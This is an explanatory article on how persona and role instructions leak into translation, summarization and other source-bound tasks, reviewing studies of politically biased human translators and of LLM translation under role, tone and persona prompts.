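# How Character and Persona Instructions Leak into Tasks Meant to Be Neutral

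## Personas, neutral tasks and what counts as a leak

A persona is a character, role, tone or outlook that an AI language model takes on when it answers. A bank may want its chatbot to be formal and brief, a games company may want a wisecracking pirate, and a researcher may ask a model to answer survey questions as a retired farmer would. The same models also translate contracts, summarize news reports and transcribe recorded speech. Most people expect the persona to make no difference to that work. The English translation of a lease, for example, should be the same whether the chatbot plays a banker or a pirate. A persona leaks when it affects such a task and nobody wanted it to.

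### How a persona reaches a model

Language models can play characters because developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A model that does this well can continue a pirate's speech as readily as a judge's. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to play one character in particular, the helpful "AI Assistant", as *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model can still play the other characters, and a few words can get it to do so.

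A persona instruction is text in a prompt that gives a model a character, role, tone or outlook. It usually sits in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by whoever deploys the model, which the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, recommends setting a role there and says one sentence is enough to affect behaviour and tone. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python."

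Users can also set a persona, either by asking the model to talk like a pirate in the middle of a conversation or by picking a ready-made persona from a menu. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT lists Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical beside the default, and the choice applies to every chat, including those already under way. Someone who picked Cynical for fun in March still has it on in June, when they paste in a letter from their landlord and ask what it means. OpenAI labelled a January 2026 change to the default personality a "Personality System Prompt Update" in its *Model Release Notes*, which suggests that at least part of a ChatGPT personality is text of the kind any developer might write.

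Character training works without any such text. It builds a personality into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method the company used for Claude 3, its first model trained this way. Researchers listed traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude then generated messages to which a trait would be relevant, wrote several replies in keeping with the trait, and ranked them by how well they fitted it. Those rankings became the training signal. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first open version of the technique, which it describes as a more effective and controlled way to shape a persona than a constraining system prompt. Users cannot delete a trained trait, even if they control the prompt and can delete any sentence in it.

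### Why the pirate also translates

Older translation programs only translated and had no character to express. With a language model, a translation request is one more message in the conversation, and deployers use the same model for both conversation and tasks like this. A sample system prompt in Anthropic's documentation names a company chatbot AcmeBot, sets a professional and concise tone, and tells it to analyse technical documents. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's voice mode, built for spoken conversation, would also interpret between two people, for example a diner and a waiter in Brazil, until told to stop.

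The arrangement is convenient, but it leaves the persona instruction in the prompt while the model does tasks that require precision. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. This mechanism doesn't switch the persona off when the conversation moves from small talk to translation, so whether the model sets the persona aside depends on what it has learned to do.

Developers do want models to set personas aside in neutral tasks. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT writes an email draft, a code snippet, a social media post or a résumé, it should follow the user's instructions and the context rather than its personality setting. These examples don't include translations or summaries, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, does cover translation. When someone asks a model to "transform" a text by translating, annotating or reformatting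 it, the model should change nothing that the user or developer did not ask it to change. In one example, a developer asks for type labels on code that seems to contain a bug, and wants only the code back. The model should add the labels and leave the bug in place. In a live chat it may point out the bug, but it still should not fix it without saying so. The document describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow it.

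### Source-bound tasks and the room they leave

Translation, summarization and transcription are source-bound tasks, meaning that the source should largely determine the output. Some choice remains, since two good translators rarely produce the same text, and the tasks differ in how much choice they leave.

Summarizing leaves more room for choice than translation or transcription. Someone cutting a thousand-word article to a hundred words has to decide which facts to keep, which one to put first and whose explanation gets its own clause. Two summaries can be accurate in every word and still give readers different ideas of who was at fault. A translator has to keep everything in the source, so the choices are limited to wording and sentence structure, and professional norms of faithfulness constrain them further. A transcriber works with words the speaker has already supplied, and decides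 only on punctuation, how to handle hesitations and false starts, and what to guess where the recording is unclear.

A persona has more room to affect a summary than a transcript, so its effects are probably larger in summaries. But each summary may be defensible, so no single one will prove a leak. A persona can change very little in a transcript, but a changed word is easy to spot by checking it against the recording.

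### Defining a leak by comparison

A persona leak is a change in a source-bound output that the persona caused and nobody asked for. This definition is counterfactual, because it depends on what the model would have produced if only the persona had been different. An odd translation is therefore not enough to show a leak. A paired comparison tests for one by running the same task on the same source with and without the persona and comparing the outputs. If the persona comes from character training, there is no sentence to remove, so the comparison needs a second model that differs only in that part of its training, which a developer can make but a customer usually cannot.

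Language models normally generate text with an element of chance, so the same prompt sent twice may return "despite the protests" and then "in spite of the protests". The noise floor is how much outputs differ between repeated runs of the same prompt. There is evidence of a persona effect when outputs with the persona differ from outputs without it by more, on average, than outputs without it differ from each other, and the excess is larger than luck in the sampling would explain. As an invented example, a model might use a loaded verb in 4 out of 100 translations without a persona and in 31 out of 100 with one. Because the model sometimes uses loaded verbs even without the persona, the evidence is the difference between the two rates, not any single translation.

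Researchers may also want to ignore effects that are too small to matter, even when they exceed the noise floor, the level of variation that chance alone could produce. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studies personas that spill over into unrelated choices. It uses a no-information prompt as its reference and sets a minimum effect size in advance. A shift counts as leakage only if it exceeds that minimum and then passes a statistical correction for running many tests.

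The harder part of the definition is "nobody asked for", because a deployer who writes a persona instruction has asked for something. One could argue that a lease in pirate English is exactly what the owner of a pirate chatbot ordered. OpenAI's *Model Spec* offers a usable answer by sorting default behaviours according to what it takes to override them. Some are guidelines, which a user can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. Other defaults, including the rule about transforming text, change only on an explicit instruction. The pirate can therefore talk like a pirate around the translation, but the translation itself stays as it would have been without the persona until somebody explicitly asks for it in pirate English. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it protects defaults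 such as objectivity because, if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the shift visible.

Some prompts still leave it unclear whether the persona should apply to a neutral task. "Stay in character at all times" does not mention translation, and its author may or may not have meant to include it. A scope clause, a sentence in the prompt specifying which tasks the persona applies to, would make the author's intent clear.

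Some personas ought to change the result. A developer who tells a model that it is an experienced legal translator, for example, is asking for better legal terminology. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that performance should respond to attributes relevant to the task and hold steady when the prompt adds irrelevant ones, such as a name or a colour. Such rules work well for expertise but less well for a political outlook, which a deployer may consider highly relevant to a news summary while a reader may not.

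### One Spanish sentence, four explanations

A plain English translation of *El gobierno aprobó la ley pese a las protestas* is "The government passed the law despite the protests." Suppose a model instead returns "The government rammed the law through despite the protests." The actors and the outcome are the same, but "rammed through" adds force, haste and disapproval that *aprobó* doesn't carry. A Spanish journalist who wanted a harsher verb could have written *impuso* ("imposed"). The second translation is less faithful, meaning that it matches the source less closely in content and stance. The wording alone can't establish what caused the difference.

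A system prompt might tell the model to play Rosa, a sharp-tongued columnist who distrusts anyone in office. The table lists four situations in which the word "rammed" might appear.

| What the user asks for | Output without Rosa | Output with Rosa | What "rammed" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translation | Nearly always "passed" | Often "rammed" | Persona leak |
| A version for a protest leaflet, as angry as the organisers are | "Rammed" | "Rammed" | Requested adaptation |
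| A translation | Usually "rammed", and governments come off badly in other sentences too | The same | Baseline bias |
| A translation | Occasionally "rammed", with other sentences wrongly softened | The same | Plain error |

Requested adaptation is a change of tone, audience or emphasis that the person who set the task asked for. It can still do harm. If the organisers print the angry version in quotation marks, as though a newspaper had written it, they mislead their readers, but the organisers are then at fault, not Rosa.

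Baseline bias is a slant that the model shows with no persona at all. Anthropic acknowledges that language models acquire biases throughout training, some intentionally and some inadvertently, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found left-libertarian leanings in widely used models. A paired comparison can't detect this slant, because it appears in both outputs and cancels out. A translation service could therefore pass a test for leaks and still slant every sentence. A persona can also reduce baseline bias. If a model says "rammed" by default and a bland corporate persona brings it back to "passed", the persona has made the translation more faithful. This is still a leak, because the persona caused a change that nobody requested.

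Distinguishing bias from error takes more than one translated sentence. A model with a weak grasp of English idiom might use "rammed through" as an ordinary phrase for passing a law against opposition, and elsewhere translate *impuso* as a tame "passed". Over a hundred sentences, its mistakes would fall on both sides, while a biased model's would consistently favor one. Errors can also be leaks if a persona makes them more frequent. If the model drops *pese a las protestas* more often as Rosa than without her, the persona caused the extra omissions, even if they have no political direction.

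Colourful wording is a poor guide to whether a persona has leaked. Suppose the source had read *El gobierno impuso la ley* and a cheerful customer-service persona produced "The government passed the law." Softening "imposed" to "passed" would also be a leak, but a reader with only the English wouldn't notice it.

A persona instruction in the prompt can cause a leak when the persona's outlook affects the model's choice of words during the task. Training can also cause a leak when a manner the developer taught for conversation spreads to translations. A customer who has only the finished model will find leaks from training hard to distinguish from baseline bias, because "rammed" then appears with no persona instruction in the prompt.

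## Human translators with political views of their own

Human translators have political opinions, and clients rarely ask them to express those opinions in a translation. A socialist translating a conservative's speech is in roughly the same position as a model told to play Rosa, the sharp-tongued columnist, and then given a news report to translate. Researchers studied the human case long before language models could be given characters. Some compared finished translations with their sources, and others timed translators at work, expecting them to slow down on content they disagreed with.

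### Two translators, two articles and two clients

In March 2008 Hungarians voted in a referendum to abolish fees for doctor's visits, hospital stays and university tuition. This was a defeat for the governing Socialist party, MSZP, and a victory for the main opposition party, Fidesz. In *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation*, Bánhegyi (2025) used two newspaper articles about the referendum to study how politics affects translators, one from the daily *Népszabadság* that favoured MSZP and one from *Magyar Nemzet* that favoured Fidesz.

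The two translators also came from opposite political sides. One, a 46-year-old woman, had supported the socialists since 1989 and subscribed to *Népszabadság*. The other, a 37-year-old man, had supported Fidesz since about 1996, worked as an unpaid activist in political campaigns and subscribed to *Magyar Nemzet*. Both had translated full-time for more than a decade, and Bánhegyi notes that both regularly took commissions from the Hungarian Prime Minister's Office.

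The two translators each translated both articles into English for both parties, producing eight translations. According to the translation brief (the client's statement of what a translation is for and who will read it), the texts would appear on the parties' English-language websites and help build their image among foreign journalists. The commission was imaginary and unpaid, but Bánhegyi asked the translators to treat it as real, and both told him they found it realistic.

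Bánhegyi compared the translations with the originals using a method he calls the Political Bias Screener, a four-part procedure for a human analyst. The analyst first checks whether the translation keeps the order of the argument (situation, problem, proposed response, and evaluation of that response), and then whether it keeps the gist. Third, the analyst uses critical discourse analysis, a family of methods for finding power and ideology in wording, to examine evaluations, metaphors and the line a text draws between "us" and "them". Finally, the analyst interprets the results with theories of political communication and compares translators with journalists.

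### What changed and what stayed

Bánhegyi found that all eight translations kept the gist and the order of the argument, but their wording shifted in the client's favour. The translators reproduced all of an article's opinions and partisan metaphors when the client shared its outlook, but only some of them when the client did not. They kept the division between "us" and "them", but the wording around it could strengthen or weaken it, and tended to suit the client. An article hostile to the client therefore often became what Bánhegyi calls a hybrid, a text with two opposing outlooks.

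The translators rarely inserted views of their own that went against the client's. If this held generally, it would be the most important result here, because it would mean that professionals can keep strong political views out of their work. But the translations also tended to undermine the dominance of the ruling elite, whatever the client expected. MSZP led the government in 2008, so deference to the client can't explain why a translation made for MSZP would do this.

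Bánhegyi concludes that translators mainly try to satisfy their clients and reproduce political bias uncritically, which makes them look like "simple programmable text producing machines." He would prefer them not to add their own ideology or amplify any they find.

The evidence doesn't support the word "uncritically." Comparing texts can't show how much thought went into them, and these two translators had clearly thought about the job. In a follow-up email, Bánhegyi asked them to confirm that they were to write two versions of each article, each suited to one client's expectations. Both replied that they had already planned to, because each party would need its own version for its campaign. So most of the changes that favoured the client were adaptations the translators had been asked to make. Such changes would have been wrong if the client had wanted a plain translation, but nobody in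 this experiment did.

### How much two people can show

Bánhegyi calls the study exploratory and says the results can't be generalised to other translators, language pairs, kinds of text or political settings. The evidence is also older than the book, since *Identifying political and ideological bias in translated newspaper articles* (2017), an article on the Screener, had presented findings from the method.

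The design supports some of its conclusions better than others. Each translator produced two versions of each article, which gives four useful comparisons for the effect of the client. The translator's politics, age and style are the same within each pair, so they can't explain the differences. The main weakness is that both translators knew they were supposed to write contrasting versions.

The evidence on the effect of the translators' own politics comes from one socialist and one Fidesz supporter. They also differ in sex, age, experience and presumably taste in English, any of which could explain a difference between their texts. Finding no difference would also be hard to interpret. The Fidesz supporter regularly translated for a government led by the party he campaigned against, so he had practice in setting his views aside. People who can't do that are unlikely to stay long in such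 work, so a study that recruits from it will tend to miss them.

The study also included no client without a political interest. Bánhegyi suggests a follow-up in which translators with opposing views translate a politically neutral text for clients with opposing ideologies or no ideology. If the client were neutral, any slant in the translation could not be an attempt to please the client.

### One article without a party as client

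Bánhegyi had already run a pilot that came close to this. In *The Translator's Ideology and the Reproduction of Superstructure* (Bánhegyi, 2009), two translators whose ages and careers match those in the book translated the *Magyar Nemzet* article for a web page about the main political events of 2008. The instructions named no party. Two people then independently sorted the sentences of the source and both translations by their role in the argument. They agreed at 0.79 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Both translations kept the structure of the original, and Bánhegyi concluded that the translators' ideology had not affected it.

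Structure is a coarse measure, though. The article attacks the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, and a translator could soften every criticism without moving any of the arguments. Bánhegyi prints both translations in full, so readers can compare the wording.

| Hungarian original | Literal meaning | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hírhedt hazugságbeszédét* | his infamous speech of lies | "his widely-known Őszöd speech" | "his infamous Őszöd speech of lies" |
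| *kortesbeszédek* | electioneering speeches | "speeches advocating the standpoint of the government" | "pro-government propaganda" |
| *gondosan homályban hagyatott* | was carefully left in the dark | "was not elaborated on" | "were deliberately cloaked" |
| *dacos* | defiant | "castigating" | "insolent" |
| *Böszme* | oaf | "Jackass" | "Dimwit" |

In the first three rows, the first translation is gentler on Gyurcsány than the original. The top row refers to a 2006 speech, later leaked, in which he admitted that his party had lied to voters. The first translation leaves out the lies, so a foreign reader would not learn from that sentence why he might want to repackage the speech. The second translation mentions them, but "propaganda" is arguably harsher than the Hungarian. The last two rows don't fit the pattern, since "castigating" isn't gentle and "jackass" is at least as rude as "dimwit".

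The article's text doesn't say who wrote which translation, so the gentler version may not be the socialist's. Bánhegyi did not analyse these contrasts as bias, and some may be slips. The first translator also turned a "speech of truth" into a "speech of justice", probably because the Hungarian word *igazság* can mean either. With one text from each person, politics, error and a personal liking for mild English are all possible explanations. The contrasts do show that a translation can pass a test limited to the structure of an argument even if it has lost much of the original's anger.

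### What published translations add

Bánhegyi reviews several studies by other researchers who compared published translations with their sources, and their findings differ on whose outlook comes through. Keshavarz and Zonoozi (2011) examined Persian translations of three English political books and concluded that the translators' own stances showed in the overall content, which contradicts Bánhegyi's result. Allawzi and colleagues (2022) compared BBC reports on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in English and Arabic. They found omissions, additions and substituted words, which they attributed to the translators' ideologies. Gu and Tipton (2020) studied twenty years of press conferences by China's premier and found that government interpreters used inclusive words such as "we" and identified with the institution they spoke for. This is closer to Bánhegyi's account of translators who side with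 the client.

People other than the translator usually work on a translation before it is published. An editor may have cut a sentence, or a news organisation may have a house term for a disputed territory. Without the translator's draft, nobody can tell who changed the text or whether the change was political. Károly (2013) found that Hungarian–English news translations altered how parts of a text related to one another, and attributed the changes to differing cultural norms rather than conscious intervention by translators. Bánhegyi accepts that this finding partly calls his own method into question, because an analyst should first set aside the changes that the languages require.

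### Timing translators at work

Experiments avoid the problem of the unknown editor. Rojo López and Ramos Caro (2014), in *The Impact of Translators' Ideology on the Translation Process*, tested whether words that clash with a translator's politics slow the translator down. Each participant read an English sentence containing an expression such as "medical abortion". A Spanish word then appeared for about 1.25 seconds, either *crimen* ("crime") or *libertad* ("freedom"). The English expression reappeared, and the participant pressed a key as soon as a translation came to mind, then typed it. The researchers measured the time to the keypress. Participants translated each of 14 expressions twice, once after a word that suited their politics and once after a word that didn't.

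Sixteen native Spanish speakers with good English volunteered, but the researchers had trouble finding conservatives. All sixteen scored in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the political test's chart, including some who belonged to right-wing parties. The researchers therefore compared the six people with the most left-wing and libertarian scores with six who had much more moderate scores, and called the moderate group conservative. These labels did match how the participants described themselves.

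Participants took significantly longer after a word that conflicted with their political views (F(1,10) = 5.57, p < 0.05). Most of the slowdown came from the left-wing group, although the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.074). Neither group was faster overall. Rojo López and Ramos Caro find this result encouraging for the profession, but average speed is a poor measure of bias, since a translator can be both fast and biased.

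The choice of words complicates the main result. For six of the seven topics, the word meant to suit conservatives was unpleasant, such as "crime", "murder", "sin" or "invasion", while the words meant to suit the left included "freedom" and "choice". If unpleasant words slow everyone down, this would add to the political effect in the left-wing group and work against it in the conservative group, producing the pattern the researchers found. The researchers suggest instead that their conservatives were too moderate to take much offence, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

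One volunteer dropped out because she could not resolve a conflict between her views and the task. She told the researchers that "crime" felt like the best description of abortion, although she knew it was not an adequate translation. The analysis therefore excludes the only person known to have felt her politics influence her choice of words.

Rojo López and Meseguer Cutillas (2021), in *The effect of attitude towards Catalonia's independence on response latency*, ran a larger study, partly to fix problems with the 2014 sample, which they describe as small, politically lopsided and lacking professional translators. Their participants were 51 third-year translation students in Barcelona, of whom 16 supported Catalan independence, 15 opposed it and 20 were neutral. The students read newspaper headlines for and against independence, then chose between a literal translation of an expression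 in each headline and one slanted towards one side. The researchers timed both the reading and the choosing.

Agreement between a student's views and the text had no significant effect on reading time (p = 0.709) or choosing time (p = 0.271). On average, students were slower to read headlines they agreed with but quicker to choose translations they agreed with. Opponents of independence read more slowly than the others, whatever the headline. But the reported statistics imply that the analysis treated about a thousand responses from only 51 people as independent, so the evidence for this group difference is weaker than it appears.

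The students in Barcelona chose between neutral and slanted wording, which is much more relevant to bias than a keypress. Rojo López and Meseguer Cutillas report how long the choices took, but not how often each side chose the slanted version. Those counts would have measured political leakage in people more directly than anything else in this literature.

A newer experiment, *When beliefs translate* (Roldán Torralba, Hidalgo Montesinos and colleagues, 2025), also found no clear effect. It timed translation students working on politically charged sentences and measured their emotional arousal, personality and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The interaction between a student's politics and those of the sentence was not significant, although progressive students tended to respond faster to progressive sentences. Students with greater working memory capacity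 were reliably faster. As in 2014, the sample was mostly progressive, so a difference between political camps would be hard to detect.

Only the 2014 experiment, which analyzed data from twelve people, found that translators were reliably slower when a text clashed with their politics. None of the three studies reports whether such a clash changed the translation itself.

### Misreading in good faith

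A translator's politics might also affect an earlier stage, when the translator is still working out what the source means. In *Translation, echoes of the mind or a very deliberate act*, Mustafa (2020) presents a translation comprehension experiment alongside theories from psychology, including schema theory, which holds that people interpret new information through frameworks they already have. Language is often ambiguous, and Mustafa argues that readers use their own beliefs to resolve the ambiguity. Mustafa proposes that a "cognitive loop", a part of the thinking process, habitually picks the meaning that fits the reader's existing beliefs.

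The Spanish verb *denunciar*, for instance, can mean to condemn an agreement in public or to give formal notice of ending it. A translator who thinks a minister talks but never acts might choose "condemned" and never notice the other meaning. This would look like manipulation to a hostile reader, even though the translator had tried to be accurate. Mustafa offers the loop as a hypothesis that, along with outside pressure, could explain apparent manipulation. A researcher could test it directly by giving the same ambiguous sentences to translators with opposing beliefs and comparing how often each group chose each meaning.

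### Which mechanisms a model could share

The choice between near-synonyms is the easiest to study in models. Bánhegyi's method of comparing words works even better on a model's output, because a researcher can count the changes over many translations of one article. Omissions are just as easy to count. Researchers can use the human studies to decide where to look, such as at evaluations, metaphors and the words around "us" and "them", but not to predict how often changes will occur.

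Slower processing has no useful counterpart in language models. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, whether or not that text suits its persona. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might grow longer when persona and source conflict, but the experiments with people measured something else. The 2014 experiment's design is more relevant than its measure, because participants saw a word just before translating that was not part of the source, and a persona instruction also comes before the source without being part of it. The extra word affected participants' timing, so the experiment gives no grounds for predicting that a persona will change a model's wording.

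A persona instruction might produce a result similar to that of Mustafa's mechanism by tipping a model towards one reading of *denunciar*. A paired comparison would detect this without anyone having to decide whether models hold beliefs.

Deference to the client seems to have kept the politics of Bánhegyi's translators out of their texts, but it is harder to transfer to a model, because a persona instruction blurs the distinction between the translator's views and the client's. The Fidesz supporter knew his own views and learned the client's from the brief, so he could write for MSZP without confusing the two. A persona instruction describes the character doing the work, much as a biography describes a translator, but it also comes from the deployer, who is the client. A model trained to follow a deployer's instructions could therefore treat Rosa's distrust of governments as part of the order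 and slant the translation to match.

No study of people can include a true paired comparison. Bánhegyi's translators could not set aside their political views to translate an article a second time, and they could not forget their first version before writing the second.

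## Role and personality prompts in translation and other exact tasks

Language models allow the paired comparison that was impossible with Bánhegyi's translators. Most researchers who have made one chose personas that they expected to help. Many people begin a request with "You are a professional translator", hoping for professional work, and others ask for a certain tone. A change of style is then a requested adaptation, but a change of meaning is not, because these users still want the same message. The question for each experiment is therefore whether the meaning changed along with the style.

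### Telling a model that it is a translator

*Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024) is an early comparison of four translation prompts, using GPT-4 in the version of ChatGPT current in May 2023. The task was to translate a 1,253-word magazine article about time travel into Chinese. One prompt only asked for a translation for professional use. Two others put a role before that request, either a professional popular science translator or a professional popular science author. The fourth had no role but gave a translation brief stating where the article came from, where the translation would appear and who would read it.

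Four university lecturers marked the results and a published human translation out of ten, without knowing which was which. The human translation averaged 7.5, the translator role 5.75, the author role 5.5, and the plain request and the brief 4.5 each. These averages are weak evidence for roles, because each prompt contributed only one translation and He did not test the marks for significance. When the lecturers marked the article passage by passage, the plain request scored slightly higher than the author role. He also scored the translations with BLEU, which counts words shared with a reference translation, and COMET, a model trained to predict human quality ratings. The translator role scored highest on both, but none of the differences that He tested was significant.

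The marks give little evidence about meaning, because He deliberately gave the lecturers no fixed criteria such as accuracy. Their comments are more informative. All four machine versions translated "physically possible" as possible according to physics, while the human translator chose a word closer to "technically". The roles didn't cause this, since the plain request had the same effect. The plain version also dropped some information in brackets. The human translation got the highest marks, yet most of the comments on it were about accuracy too. Its translator had turned the subheading "Time Without Beginning" into "a story without beginning". Readers may forgive a change of meaning if they like the style, so a high overall mark isn't evidence of faithfulness.

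Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They used four kinds of prompt: a plain request, an expert role, a description of the editorial's context, and a brief that combined role and context with the audience and purpose. They wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which gave 48 translations. The language of the prompt made almost no difference. Two annotators with professional experience marked the errors and settled their disagreements. Each translation started at ten points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

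| Prompt | Average score | Awkward phrasing | Unidiomatic phrasing | Mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.84 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Expert role | 8.35 | 29 | 40 | 3 |
| Context | 8.30 | 22 | 41 | 3 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 19 | 40 | 3 |

The error counts are totals over the twelve translations made with each type of prompt. The role, the context and the brief all made the Chinese less awkward, but only the plain request produced no mistranslations. The brief produced three, even though it explicitly asked the model to convey the author's opinion accurately, and it still got the best score. Under this scoring scheme, a mistranslation counts no more than a clumsy sentence of the same severity, so a prompt can make a translation less accurate and still raise its score.

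Nine mistranslations are too few to show that the prompts caused them. If each error had been equally likely under any of the four prompts, the plain request would have had none about 7.5 percent of the time by chance. The errors are also spread suspiciously evenly, with three for each of the longer prompts and three for each prompt language. A single difficult passage in one editorial would produce this pattern if the model misread it under every longer prompt in all three languages but never under the plain request. In that case the prompt would have affected the meaning of the translation, but the role would not explain the errors, because the context prompt contained no role and had just as many.

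The evidence for a gain in style is stronger, but it has weaknesses too. Lai and Li report that the role, the context and the brief all beat the plain request by a statistically significant margin. However, there were only four editorials, and their test counts each one three times, once per prompt language. The role prompt also asked for Chinese that was accurate, fluent and stylistically appropriate, which the plain request did not, so that wording may explain some of the role prompt's gain.

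### Asking for a tone or a personality

An instruction about tone is closer to the personas that companies give their chatbots. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had models translate 504 English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a sentence or two about the setting and tone. One such instruction was to translate the sentence as a casual, sarcastic message between two friends. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked major and minor errors in each translation and scored it out of 100 on how well it kept the meaning and, separately, on how well it suited the purpose. Native speakers also scored a sample, and their scores for meaning correlated with Gemini's at 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the language.

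In the three larger models, all from Google's Gemma family, the instructions raised the score for purpose by 9 to 11 points on average and the score for meaning by 2 to 4 points, so adjusting the tone did not reduce accuracy on average. One likely reason the instructions helped is that English leaves out information that other languages require. A French translator has to decide whether "you" is the formal *vous* or the familiar *tu*, and the instruction determines which is appropriate. An unrelated persona could lead the model to choose the wrong one. A chatbot with a chummy persona might use *tu* throughout a landlord's letter, which would make the landlord sound like a friend without adding or omitting any facts.

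An average can also hide small changes of meaning. One of the paper's examples is "I am glad that you agree." Without an instruction, the model translated this into stiff but accurate French. When told to be casual and sarcastic, it produced *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. The last word means something like "in the end" and implies that the friend took some persuading, which the English doesn't say. Someone who asked for sarcasm might be delighted with that addition, but it would be a persona leak if it came from a forgotten Cynical setting.

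The effect depended heavily on the kind of text. On a second set of texts, the 27-billion-parameter model's score for purpose rose by 20 to 26 points on social media posts in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, but changed by only −1 to +2 points on news. The news result is weak evidence that personas leave news translation unaffected, because Merx and colleagues had a model write each instruction to suit the text. An instruction for a news report would therefore describe roughly how the model would have translated it anyway. The result may not hold for a persona whose tone clashes with the news.

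Harmless instructions about audience caused more basic trouble in the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In translations into Javanese, complete failures rose from 7.0 percent of outputs without the instructions to 45.5 percent with them. The model mostly wrote in the wrong language, often Indonesian, but sometimes it answered a question in the source instead of translating it. Its average score for meaning across the five languages fell by 4.7 points. Extra training on a larger model's translations cut the Javanese failures to 4.0 percent.

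Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition*, asked GPT-4o to express the original author's personality when translating. They needed training data in languages other than English for software that guesses people's personality from their writing. They took English essays and forum posts by writers with known personality labels, told the model each writer's traits, such as high openness and low agreeableness, and had it translate the text into French, Malay, Japanese or Chinese with vocabulary, grammar and style to match. The researchers requested this adaptation, and it arguably makes the translation more faithful, since an abrasive writer should also sound abrasive in Japanese.

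The labels made personality easier to recognise. A classifier trained only on the English essays was 59.2 percent accurate on English, where guessing would give 50. It was 53.2 percent accurate on plain translations and 56.6 percent accurate on translations made with the labels. Ordinary translation seems to have removed much of the writers' personality, and the labels seem to have restored about half of what was lost.

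The model may instead have exaggerated, adding signs of low agreeableness because the prompt mentioned it. Tan and colleagues checked for this by asking a language model to flag translations that stated a trait outright or added something in keeping with it. It flagged almost none of the essays. It flagged many forum posts, but mostly the same ones in both versions, because the writers had been discussing their personality types. These checks make crude additions unlikely, but confirming that the meaning survived would take a bilingual reader, and the study had none.

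In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), Scalena, Sarti and colleagues gave three small models 20 passages by a particular literary translator and asked them to imitate that translator's style. A classifier attributed 8 to 10 percent of the models' ordinary translations to the intended translator, and 24 to 32 percent of the imitations. Overall quality, as measured by COMET, stayed level or rose slightly. But COMET is a crude measure for this purpose. A stray *finalement* would hardly affect an average over whole novels, and Merx and colleagues found that scores from a newer version of COMET usually fell when they added instructions, even where their judge thought that both tone and meaning had improved.

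Imitating a translator can also conflict with being faithful to the author. In one passage of the Italian *Pinocchio*, the sea plays *scherzi*, or jokes. One published translation renders these as "funny tricks", and another as "extraordinary changes". A model that perfectly imitated the second translator would sometimes have to depart from the Italian.

### Eight models with and without a role

These translation experiments are small or rely on average scores. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a much larger paired comparison for other kinds of work in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations for requests that gave the model a role and a substantial task, such as writing a clinical guideline as a cardiologist. They turned each request into a pair that differed only in the role, and discarded tasks that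 made no sense without one.

They then attached the same one to three rules to both versions. A rule might ban commas or certain words, demand exactly eight sentences, or require a fixed closing phrase. A program can check such rules objectively, and an answer passed only if it obeyed all of them. A language model rated the quality of the content by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions and converting the results to a scale from 1 to 5. A simulated user kept most conversations going for five turns. Each of the eight models took part in about 2,680 conversations, half of them with a persona.

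Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a persona, then the result with one. "Expert depth" is the score for reasoning at a specialist's level. "Non-fabrication" is the score for avoiding names, statistics and references that the conversation doesn't support.

| Model | Obeyed every rule | Expert depth | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 |
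| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 |

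Every model became worse at following the rules, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Six of the eight gave clearly more expert answers. Llama's gain in depth was too small to distinguish from zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained none. The judge rated Claude's answers slightly less correct and less complete than before. Both models still became worse at following the rules, so deeper answers don't fully explain the decline.

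The gains in depth depend somewhat on the judge. The main judge was the largest Qwen model, which was also one of the eight under test. Ji and colleagues had four models re-score 200 pairs of its answers. The gain was about 0.3 to 0.4 points when scored by Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8. Three human annotators who scored 100 pairs agreed closely with the main judge on depth, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

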